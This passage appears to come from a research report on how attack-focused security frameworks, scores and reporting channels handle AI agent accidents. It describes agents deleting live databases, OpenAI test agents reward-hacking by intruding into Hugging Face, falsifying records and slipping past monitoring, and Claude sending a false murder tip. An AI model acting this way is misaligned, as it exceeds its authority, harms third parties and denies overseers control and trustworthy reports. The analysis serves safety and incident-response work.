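| Persistence | – | They kept a foothold until Hugging Face removed it |
| Privilege escalation | The agent used a token with far more authority than its task needed | They gained administrator-level access |
| Defence evasion | – | Partly: they tried to falsify records of their actions, mainly to mislead the scorer |
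| Credential access | The agent searched for a token and found one | They collected internal credentials |
| Discovery | Loosely: the agent looked through files, but did not check what else used the volume | They explored internal systems |
| Lateral movement | The agent went from a staging task to the live system | They moved between internal clusters |
| Collection | – | They gathered private data |
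| AI attack staging | – | Partly: they prepared ways to fool the scorer |
| Command and control | – | They coordinated through the message board and public services |
| Exfiltration | – | Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset |
| Impact | The agent deleted live data | Partly: they caused a large clean-up, but had not set out to disrupt anything |

For PocketOS, five of the 16 columns have an entry, and even these fit badly. Discovery is the clearest example. MITRE describes it as adversaries exploring a system to orient themselves before they act. An analyst who recorded the agent's search for a token under Discovery would be counting exploration against it, but the agent explored too little. If it had found out which environments shared the volume, it might well have stopped before causing the loss.

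The security company Aviatrix has mapped what is evidently the same deletion to ATT&CK. It places the agent's encounter with the mismatched credential, and its use of the token, in a stage called "Initial Compromise". The techniques it lists include Valid Accounts, Data Destruction and Inhibit System Recovery, and the last two describe the damage accurately. But there was no initial compromise, because PocketOS had installed the agent and given it the work. An investigator who took that label seriously would look for a point of entry that did not exist.

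Several facts that mattered at PocketOS have no cell in an attack matrix. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone had told the agent what to do about a mismatched credential, so it had to interpret the task itself. Crane had created a token without realising that it had authority over the whole account. The backups he could see were on the same volume as the data. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but a deletion made through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. A matrix has a place for the agent's use of the token, but not for the decisions by PocketOS and Railway that made that use so destructive.

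The Hugging Face column is much fuller, with 12 clear entries and three partial ones. It is a good record of what happened to Hugging Face, and a defender there could use it to work out which servers to check and which credentials to replace. In its own mapping, the security company Deepwatch names "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the "Intrusion Set", a term analysts normally use for the activity of one hostile group.

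OpenAI would learn less from the table, because an analyst could fill in 15 columns correctly and still not know why the failure happened. The table has no entry for the impossible tasks, the agents' false belief about the scorer, the lack of an acceptable way to give up, or the decision to run the tests without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI would need to change those things to prevent a repeat.

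### Five blind spots

The published accounts from Crane, Railway and OpenAI do not mention ATLAS, so there is no evidence that a matrix misled any of them. The gaps described below follow from how a matrix works, and the two incidents show how each gap could harm a team that relied on a matrix.

**Analysis starts from a motive.** MITRE's entry on red teams tells them to define "the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources, and constraints" and then pick relevant techniques from ATLAS. At PocketOS, a team doing this might have considered thieves who wanted payment details, or extortionists who would destroy data unless the company paid. Extortion would have led the team to think about deletion, and perhaps to find the token, but not to examine a routine staging task with a mismatched credential, because nobody who wished PocketOS harm would start there. The entry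 also asks teams to document the "potential consequences of failure or misuse", but the exercises they then plan and run are all simulated attacks.

OpenAI's agents did have a goal, and a team could have anticipated it by considering what an agent might do to get a passing score on a task it could not solve. A list of likely adversaries would not have helped, because it would be very unlikely to include someone who breaks into a company to find out how a test is marked.

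**Likelihood depends on attackers' skill and interest.** MITRE grades each technique by whether anyone has used it, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense recently added a filter for these grades so that users can set priorities. This makes sense for attacks, because criminals copy methods that work. The likelihood of an accident depends more on how much people use the system. If each task carries a small, independent chance *p* of a destructive mistake, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 50,000 and a company's agents perform 200 tasks a day, the chance of at least one destructive mistake in 250 days is about 63%. Doubling the number of daily tasks raises that chance to 86%, even if attackers' skill and interest stay the same. A small supplier of car-rental software may reasonably rate itself an unlikely target and still face a similar risk of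 an accident.

Railway's support forum contained hints that such deletions were not rare. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API command deletes a volume immediately and permanently. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo described asking an agent to analyse a connection error, after which it deleted the database's disk and set up an empty one. Two complaints can't establish a rate, and it is unclear whether an agent was involved in the first. Still, a team would need this kind of evidence to estimate the likelihood of an accident, though not to catalogue attackers' methods.

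The same reasoning applies to OpenAI. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a test, and with that many attempts, even rare behaviour was likely to occur. Tasks that no earlier model had solved made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

**Detection relies on signs of malice, which an authorised agent may not show.** Railway's API handled the deletion like a command from a customer's own deployment scripts, because the token was valid and allowed it. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace argues in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) that behaviour like the agent's would still look highly anomalous and should raise an alert. But she adds that "alerting is not prevention", and an alert about a deletion that takes nine seconds will almost certainly arrive too late.

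The Hugging Face intrusion is partly a counterexample, because it looked like an attack and tools designed to catch attackers caught it, first at Hugging Face and later at OpenAI. The earlier signs looked less alarming. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of a shared internal service, and OpenAI's security team opened an incident. The team blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. The leaders of that response did not realise what the board meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

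OpenAI has since estimated that its monitors of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had switched them on for these tests. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it is plausible because such a monitor can detect an agent writing about going beyond its task whether or not the agent has any hostile intent.

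Signs of malice can also be misleading after the event. According to the training organisation SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not distinguish leftover test code from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside a system. Rebuilding was cautious, but much of the work may have been unnecessary.

Teams look up mitigations by technique, so a hazard that matches no technique has no obvious remedy. Some of MITRE's mitigations also apply only when an attack is possible. In its entry on guidelines for generative AI, MITRE recommends that agents request human approval for irreversible actions "when untrusted content is in context", meaning text from outside that could contain hidden instructions. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had read any such text, so a team that followed this advice to the letter would not have required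 approval for the deletion.

Even a relevant mitigation can be hard to find. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added an entry on limiting the resources that AI workloads consume. It recommends capping retries and running time, and setting safe conditions for stopping. OpenAI found that most of the agents behind the intrusion had spent an extremely large amount of effort on reasoning, so such caps might have ended many of the runs before they led to trouble. But MITRE presents the measure as a way to stop one workload from exhausting shared resources, so someone worried about what a stuck agent might do would have little reason to look there.

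**A fully covered matrix looks like a safe system.** Security teams often colour in a matrix to show which techniques they can detect or block. MITRE's own researchers have warned against reading too much into these charts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense promotes a way to measure detection "beyond an ATT&CK heatmap". A summary beneath a post by Sundar (2026) on the centre's website describes a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, in which high coverage of techniques could "mask gaps" in coverage of the different ways to carry them out.

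Those warnings concern the quality of the defences behind each cell, and a team can respond by testing each cell more thoroughly. But more testing will not reveal a hazard that has no cell. Even if PocketOS had covered all 16 columns perfectly, 11 of them would have been irrelevant to the deletion, and nothing on the chart would have shown that its visible backups were on the same volume as its data.

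Something similar seems to have happened with Railway's evaluations, which are a different kind of test. Crane reports that when he told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the chief executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Railway does evaluate its own agent, which shows users destructive changes for review. But PocketOS was using a different agent, which called an older part of the API directly. The evaluations may have been good, but they apparently didn't cover that route.

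### Does it matter who acts?

A security engineer could reply that most of this doesn't matter, because a technique has the same effect whoever carries it out, and a good mitigation works against both a thief and a mistaken agent. If a token in a forgotten file can delete a company's data, the company should restrict the token, whoever might find it. On this view, a team that plans against attackers is also protected from accidents without extra effort.

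Many practitioners reacted to PocketOS in this way. In Alger's article, John Gallagher of Viakoo says the agent "didn't hack the PocketOS environment, it was handed the keys", and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the incident an access control failure. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account, minimal permissions and an audit trail, which are all standard measures against intruders.

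One way to check the reply is to look at the 37 mitigations in ATLAS. Seven of them would probably have helped at PocketOS, although three of those seven are versions of least privilege.

| Mitigation in ATLAS | What it could have changed at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Permissions for privileged agents, for single-user agents and for agents' tools (three entries) | The agent would have had no access to a token that could delete live data |
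| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions | A person would have seen the deletion before it happened |
| Generative AI Guardrails | A check outside the model could have blocked an irreversible command |
| Segmentation of AI Agent Components | An isolated workspace could have kept the agent away from the token or from Railway's live systems |
| Generative AI Model Alignment | Better training might have kept the agent within its task |

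This substantially supports the reply. Any one of the first six defences might have been enough, and none requires an attacker to be present. A company that applied this part of ATLAS thoroughly would probably have kept its data, even if it had never considered an accident. How well such defences perform in tests is a separate question.

None of the 37 mitigations in ATLAS covers backing up an organisation's data or making deletions reversible. The closest is Memory Hardening, under which teams keep earlier versions of an agent's own memory so that they can restore them. ATT&CK does include data backup, so a team that used both tables would find it, but a team that used only ATLAS would not. At PocketOS, an offsite copy reduced what would have been a permanent loss to a weekend of disruption. Railway has since added a similar safeguard by delaying deletions through its API for 48 hours, so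 that "a runaway script or an overeager agent can't wipe out data" in one step (Railway, 2026). The delay would also hinder a malicious intruder, which suggests that measures against accidents can help against attacks, as well as the reverse.

ATLAS has more than 50 case studies, and all of the first 13 involve an adversary. The closest to an incident without one is an exposure at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Clearview had misconfigured its source code repository, so anyone could register an account and find credentials and 70,000 video samples. Security researchers discovered the mistake, but MITRE lists them as the actor and explains what "a bad actor" could have done with the access. In another case, where somebody flooded a virus-sharing service with altered samples, MITRE lists the actor as "Unknown". A team that learned from these cases would see plenty of careless configuration,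 but only as something for somebody else to exploit.

The reply also assumes that the team already knows about the hazard. Least privilege would have saved PocketOS only if somebody had applied it to that token, and Crane believed the token could only manage domains. He would have needed a reason to check. A team that worked through the matrix carefully might have found one by considering what a thief could do with every credential in the company's files. A team short of time would more likely have started with the credentials that seemed dangerous, and this token didn't seem dangerous.

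Another version of the reply is to treat the agent itself as the adversary, as Deepwatch did. This works quite well for overreach. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses, shared what they found and tried to tamper with records, so a defender who had planned for a clever intruder would have been roughly prepared for them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were behind it, which is good evidence that responders do not always need to know that.

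An attack matrix works less well for mistakes. The agent at PocketOS did not hide or adapt to any defence, and when Crane asked what it had done, it told him. If his team had planned for a hostile agent, they might have spent their effort guarding against concealment and deception. They needed to tell the agent clearly when to stop and ask, and to label plainly the volume that held the live data. MITRE has no reason to list either measure, because neither would slow down an attacker, and a label might even help one.

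OpenAI's response in early July shows the limits of the reply most clearly. The security team closed the route it knew about, as it would have for a human intruder, and the agents soon found others because they still had the same impossible tasks. A persistent human attacker might also have come back, and a defender can seldom change an attacker's motive. But OpenAI controlled both the tasks and the training that had made its agents so reluctant to give up. It has since begun to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

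## Do other security frameworks, scores and reporting channels cover accidents?

Many security frameworks cover accidents, at least formally. The US government's general guidance on risk has included them since 2012, and the best-known lists of AI weaknesses have several entries that don't require an attacker. ATLAS leaves accidents out because MITRE chose a narrower scope than most similar frameworks have. Severity scores and reporting channels cover accidents less well. The usual scores depend on how easily somebody could exploit a flaw, and most channels accept only reports of exploitable flaws or very serious harm, so people often have nowhere to report an ordinary accident.

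### NIST's general guide and its catalogue of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers accidents as well as attacks in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), whose current version dates from 2012. The guide defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact organizational operations", among other things, and sorts threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are people or groups who intend harm. Accidental sources are "erroneous actions taken by individuals in the course of executing their everyday responsibilities". Structural sources are failures of equipment or software, and environmental sources are disasters and outages outside the organisation's control. An appendix lists examples of events with no adversary, such as disk errors, floods and incorrect privilege settings. Crane's token at PocketOS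 would fit under incorrect privilege settings.

NIST also has analysts rate the likelihood of an attack by the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and the likelihood of any other event by its estimated frequency. "Moderate" means between one and ten times a year. A company whose agents perform 50,000 tasks a year, with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a destructive mistake on each task, should expect one such mistake a year, which is at the bottom of the moderate band.

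Agents don't fit this scheme neatly, because NIST wrote it before they existed. An agent is not one of the "individuals" who make accidental errors. An agent's mistake isn't a structural failure either, since for software NIST means breakdowns caused by ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond expected limits, and the agent at PocketOS was running normally. A team could adapt the scheme slightly by treating the agent as a privileged user who sometimes errs, but it would have to think of doing so itself.

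NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning has a much narrower scope, given in its subtitle as "attacks and mitigations". It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of those five dimensions describe an attacker, so the taxonomy has no entries for accidents, and they would be hard to add. NIST covers accidents in its 2024 profile of generative AI, which lists 12 risks. A security team that uses only the taxonomy will miss all of these except information security. The risks it misses include confabulation, which is false output that a model presents with confidence.

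### What OWASP's lists include

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses in software, has one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. The 2025 edition of the language-model list has ten entries, and at least two plainly include accidents.

Excessive Agency is the more relevant to agents. OWASP defines it as a weakness that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It lists three underlying causes: the agent has more functions than it needs, more permissions than it needs, or too much freedom to act without a check. All three were present in the PocketOS case. OWASP advises requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions, whether or not untrusted content is involved. The MITRE entry does include a condition about untrusted content,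 and would have allowed the PocketOS deletion.

The other entry is Misinformation. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company releases a medical chatbot without properly checking its accuracy. Patients come to harm and the company loses a lawsuit, and OWASP points out that this didn't require a malicious attacker. Even the entry on prompt injection covers accidents. In one scenario, a company puts a hidden instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant who is unaware of the instruction triggers it by asking a chatbot to improve a CV for the job.

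OWASP still writes mainly for people who expect attacks. Its example scenario for Excessive Agency is a malicious email that tricks a mail assistant into forwarding private messages. A team that based its tests on the scenarios would include that attack but might never try an ambiguous request from an honest user.

OWASP's list for agents dates from December 2025. Kumar and colleagues used it to index the Agent Incident Registry and specified the minimum evidence required to assign each code. The table's last column is based on their rules, which are sometimes broader than OWASP's descriptions.

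| Entry in OWASP's list for agents | Evidence the registry requires | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent | Yes |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | No |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation or inherited privileges | Not necessarily |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component is hostile, compromised or altered | Yes |
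| Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs by a route that should not have allowed it | No |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later decisions | Not necessarily |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody forges, intercepts or alters a message between agents | Yes |
| Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began | No |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it | No |
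| Rogue Agents | The agent does harm outside its function or authorised scope | No |

By these rules, only three of the ten entries require an attacker. But words like "exploitation", "abuse" and "poisoning" in the entry names imply one, so a pharmacist worried about trusting a mistaken answer would be unlikely to look under Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. OWASP's wording can also be narrower than the registry's, as in the rogue-agents entry. OWASP describes rogue agents as malicious or compromised, yet one of its own examples is an agent that nobody has compromised, which is told to reduce cloud costs and finds that the cheapest course is to delete the company's backups.

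Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one of the ten codes to all 451 records that they judged to be within the list's scope. The 36 they judged out of scope were mostly perception and planning errors by machines that don't use generative AI. This appears to be a strong result for OWASP, because the registry includes 92 events with no adversary.

The result is weaker than it looks. The codes overlap, and 350 records carry more than one. For 175 records, the only codes come from rules that Kumar and colleagues wrote themselves, and they warn that full coverage is not independent validation. The PocketOS deletion shows how easy it is to find a code. It is tool misuse if the token counts as part of what PocketOS had granted the agent, and otherwise it is privilege abuse or the work of a rogue agent.

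The mapping shows that OWASP's categories are broad enough to include accidents once someone knows what happened. It doesn't show that a team reading the list beforehand would have predicted them, which is what the team needs. It also doesn't test whether OWASP's remedies would have worked.

### Microsoft's two taxonomies

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy Microsoft published in 2019, explicitly separates attacks from accidents. Microsoft later referred engineers and policymakers to it when it released the forerunner of ATLAS. The taxonomy lists 11 intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional failures are reward hacking, side effects, shifts between training data and real conditions, natural inputs that happen to cause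 errors, common corruptions such as blur or noise, and incomplete testing.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. It is close to the cause that METR found for the Hugging Face intrusion. ATLAS has no entry for that cause, but Microsoft had one seven years before the intrusion. The matrix that Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020 covered only intentional failures.

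In 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failures in agents. It classifies them as security or safety failures rather than by intent, and marks which are new to agents and which already existed. It includes misinterpretation of instructions, hallucination, incorrect permissions and excessive agency, all of which can occur without an attacker. The red team drew the list partly from its own exercises, and the taxonomy's detailed case study is an attack that plants false memories in an email assistant.

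The criticism of attack matrices therefore also applies to NIST's adversarial taxonomy, but not to SP 800-30, OWASP or Microsoft. These broader frameworks mostly name types of problem. A team that reads "excessive agency" knows what kind of problem to look for, but still has to work out what each of its agents could delete.

### Scoring an accident with CVSS

Security teams usually have more problems than they can fix at once, so they rank them by score. The most common score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The base score combines how much damage a flaw allows with how easy it is to exploit.

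Suppose a charity delivers meals to housebound people. A coordinator asks the charity's AI agent to clear old test entries from the client database. The live table still has "test" in its name from the charity's trial year, and the agent deletes it. The drivers' app stops working and 300 people get no lunch. The accompanying table applies the base metrics of CVSS version 3.1 to this accident.

| Metric | What it measures in an attack | The charity's accident |
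|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, because the agent reached the database remotely; or local, because it was working inside the charity's system |
| Attack complexity | How far success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, because nothing stood in the way; or high, because it took an unlucky name |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs first | Low, because the agent had an ordinary account; or high, because that account could delete tables |
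| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None, because the agent acted alone; or required, because the coordinator typed the request |
| Scope | Whether damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own authority | Unchanged, if the agent and database count as one system |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | None |
| Integrity | Loss of correct data | High |
| Availability | Loss of service | High |

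The final three metrics still make sense, because deleted data and a dead app are the same whoever caused them. The first four no longer do, because each measures an obstacle in an attacker's way, and an analyst has to invent an attacker before answering. User interaction is the oddest case, because an analyst can't say whether the coordinator counts as someone "besides the attacker" when there is no attacker.

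These choices affect the result. When scope is unchanged, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)], where *C*, *I* and *A* are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Here they are 0, 0.56 and 0.56, so impact is 5.18.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × the weights for the first four metrics. With the first reading in each row this is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. With the second it is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.33.

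The same missed lunches score either 8.1 ("high") or 5.6 ("medium") under CVSS, depending only on the answers to questions about an attacker who didn't exist. The 300 people don't affect either score, because the base metrics measure damage to data and services. In practice the charity would probably never get a score, since CVSS applies to vulnerabilities and the charity's database executed a valid command.

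DREAD, an older method from Microsoft, has a similar problem. An analyst rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averages the ratings. Suppose the charity gives 8 out of 10 for damage, 8 for affected users and 4 for reproducibility, which it takes to mean how often the agent would repeat the mistake. Those three ratings average 6.7. If the charity also gives 0 for exploitability and discoverability because there is no attacker, the average falls to 4, even though the harm is the same.

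Khlaaf objected to both methods in March 2023, when some researchers were proposing bug bounties that would rank AI harms with DREAD-style scores. Khlaaf argued that such scores are subjective, lack academic rigour, and rate individual vulnerabilities when the danger may lie in the design of the whole system. The charity example supports the first complaint. It also supports the third, because the weakness was the combination of an agent with deletion rights, a misleading name and no confirmation step. Khlaaf preferred to rate a hazard by its severity and probability, neither of which depends on an attacker.

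The scores have changed since then, but not enough to answer the objection. FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023 with a safety metric, which lets a vendor record that a vulnerability could injure people. That metric is supplemental and does not change the score, but an organisation can raise its own score if a failure in a connected system could hurt someone. This would let the charity's missed meals count towards its score. But the questions about attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction remain, and FIRST added another about attack requirements.

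OWASP is developing a separate score for agents, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8 by 2026. Version 0.5 averaged a CVSS base score with ratings for features such as autonomy and access to tools, then adjusted the result for how mature the known exploits were. Rating autonomy is an improvement, because an agent with more freedom can do more damage by mistake. But scoring an accident still requires a CVSS base score, with all the same guesses.

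### Where can somebody report an accident?

A researcher who finds a security flaw can normally report it privately to the vendor, which fixes it before the details become public. Many vendors pay for such reports through bug bounties. The flaw may also receive a number in CVE, the international list of known vulnerabilities. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited", causing damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

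That definition excludes much of what goes wrong with AI. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with its models' behaviour, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is fair for a model that sometimes misreads instructions, since there may be no line of code to correct. Several developers have since offered money for jailbreaks, but those are attacks too, and someone whose agent has deleted the wrong files has no exploit to submit. The Railway customers who lost their volumes wrote to a support forum, where staff try to help one customer at a time.

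In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a wider reporting system for AI "flaws", which would include safety problems and other unwanted effects as well as vulnerabilities. They proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. Such a centre would suit AI well because many products use the same few models. However, the proposal mainly concerns outside evaluators who look for problems, rather than people who run into them, such as an employee who has just lost a database.

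The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which has been public for several years, accepts problems of ethics and performance, including inaccuracy and drift, as well as security problems. One of its reports concerns a model that rates the mood of a text. The model gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", depending on the country, which matters even if nobody attacks the model. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counts only 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. Accepting accidents is evidently not enough to attract many reports. The paper also notes that AVID concentrates on problems in development and does not yet cover how people operate a system.

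The AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects news instead of relying on submissions. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers tests in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The monitor's automatic explanation classes the incident as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, with no attacker involved. The monitor could classify the incident only after Anthropic had made it public.

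### What the law requires

Under the main AI laws, whether an incident must be reported doesn't depend on who caused it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report within two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. If one of the charity's clients had ended up in hospital because they had gone without a meal, the harm could count whether a thief or a misnamed table had caused it, as long as the reporting duty covered that kind of system.

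California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to developers of the most capable models, and its "critical safety incidents" are of four types:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

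Only the item on weights concerns intruders, and even that item could cover an accident. The deception item requires no actual harm, so it covers some near misses, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Sidhu and colleagues add that New York has adopted the same definition.

Accidents therefore fall within both laws in principle, but most fall below the thresholds. PocketOS was disrupted for a weekend and recovered its data, which is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The Hugging Face intrusion involved a loss of control, but nobody died or was injured. Lawyers could argue about whether the deception clause applies, since OpenAI's agents did bypass their controls, and the test was meant to measure their skill at exploiting flaws, not to tempt them to escape.

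High reporting thresholds keep trivial reports from overwhelming regulators, but they also exclude near misses, which can reveal a hazard before it kills someone. In aviation, crews can report close calls through a voluntary system run by NASA. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### The false murder tip

Even a broad reporting rule depends on somebody noticing the incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it for more than two months.

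Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about a real killing on the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders, and sent a false tip through the witness form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not forbidden all form submissions.

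The harm was slight. The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective, according to the police statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This was partly luck, because a spam filter is built to detect junk mail and cannot tell whether a witness is lying. A slightly different message might have led an investigator to question people on the street it named.

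Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. That date is less certain than the others because Novaknown is a blog. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. If the dates are right, 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The deadlines in both the AI Act and SB 53 start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so neither would have shortened those 72 days, even if a false tip had met their thresholds.

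Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other behaviour in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

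Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in all the cases it has found. Running commands on somebody else's server looks like an intrusion, and a well-defended site might raise an alarm. The police site, by contrast, received a properly completed form, which is an ordinary use of the site, and the model used a browser it was supposed to use.

Anthropic says that most of the behaviour is "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip seems different, because no restriction blocked the model. It did the sort of thing Anthropic had asked for, but on a page where a sensible person would have refused. This looks more like a failure with no attacker than agent overreach, and the gap in Anthropic's instructions seems to be part of the cause.

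The tip fits awkwardly into the broader frameworks. NIST's definition of a threat includes harm to other organisations, but only through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. A lie submitted through a public form is hard to class as any of these. OWASP's Misinformation entry fits better. CVSS can't score the incident, because neither the form nor the browser had a flaw.

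Such events can be hard to find afterwards. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four earlier cases, all in security tests, in which a model entered real systems after a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered in August while staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

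That search was for intrusions or anything as serious. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it reportedly found the tip. It is not clear whether the 481 million transcripts included the tip, but a reviewer looking for intrusions would have had little reason to look closely at a completed form.

Automatic monitors also miss many more ordinary incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. People can report an incident when they notice the damage, as Crane's customers did when they arrived for their cars. In Philadelphia, only a police officer reading the spam folder might have noticed. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

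## Do defences and tests built for attackers work when there is none?

Some defences built for attackers also work when there is no attacker. Limiting what an agent can do, for example with narrow permissions, can stop both an attacker and an agent that makes a mistake. But scanning for malicious text doesn't help when nobody has written any. Tests have a similar weakness, because a model that ignores every injected instruction may still delete the wrong files during ordinary work. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt incidents from their catalogue offline and ran current models on them to see whether the harm recurred.

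### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, an online community for entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted live records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The reported cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared one database. Wang and colleagues tested this claim by rebuilding the situation as an experiment. The agent works under a code freeze, and a user reports a broken search function. The project's documentation mentions that the tests and the live site use the same database, and the tests begin by recreating the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live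 records.

The rebuild comes with a matched control, a copy that differs only in lacking the suspected cause. The bug, the task and the freeze are the same, but the tests use a temporary database. Each model works through both versions several times, and the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without the hazard)

The experimenters add or remove the hazard, so nothing else should differ between the two versions. If τ is above zero, the shared database causes deletions by that model in that rebuild. After each session, code checks the database for harm. Before any model was tested, a deliberately reckless script had to cause the harm in the incident version and fail to cause it in the control.

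The five models deleted the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the reported cause. But the rate varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted them in one of three sessions. Most of the deletions therefore probably came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model.

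### Results across 108 rebuilds

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, and all but two of the rebuilds had at least one control version. Each model, including the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, ran three times in every version. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna caused it in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, a difference (τ) of about 18 percentage points.

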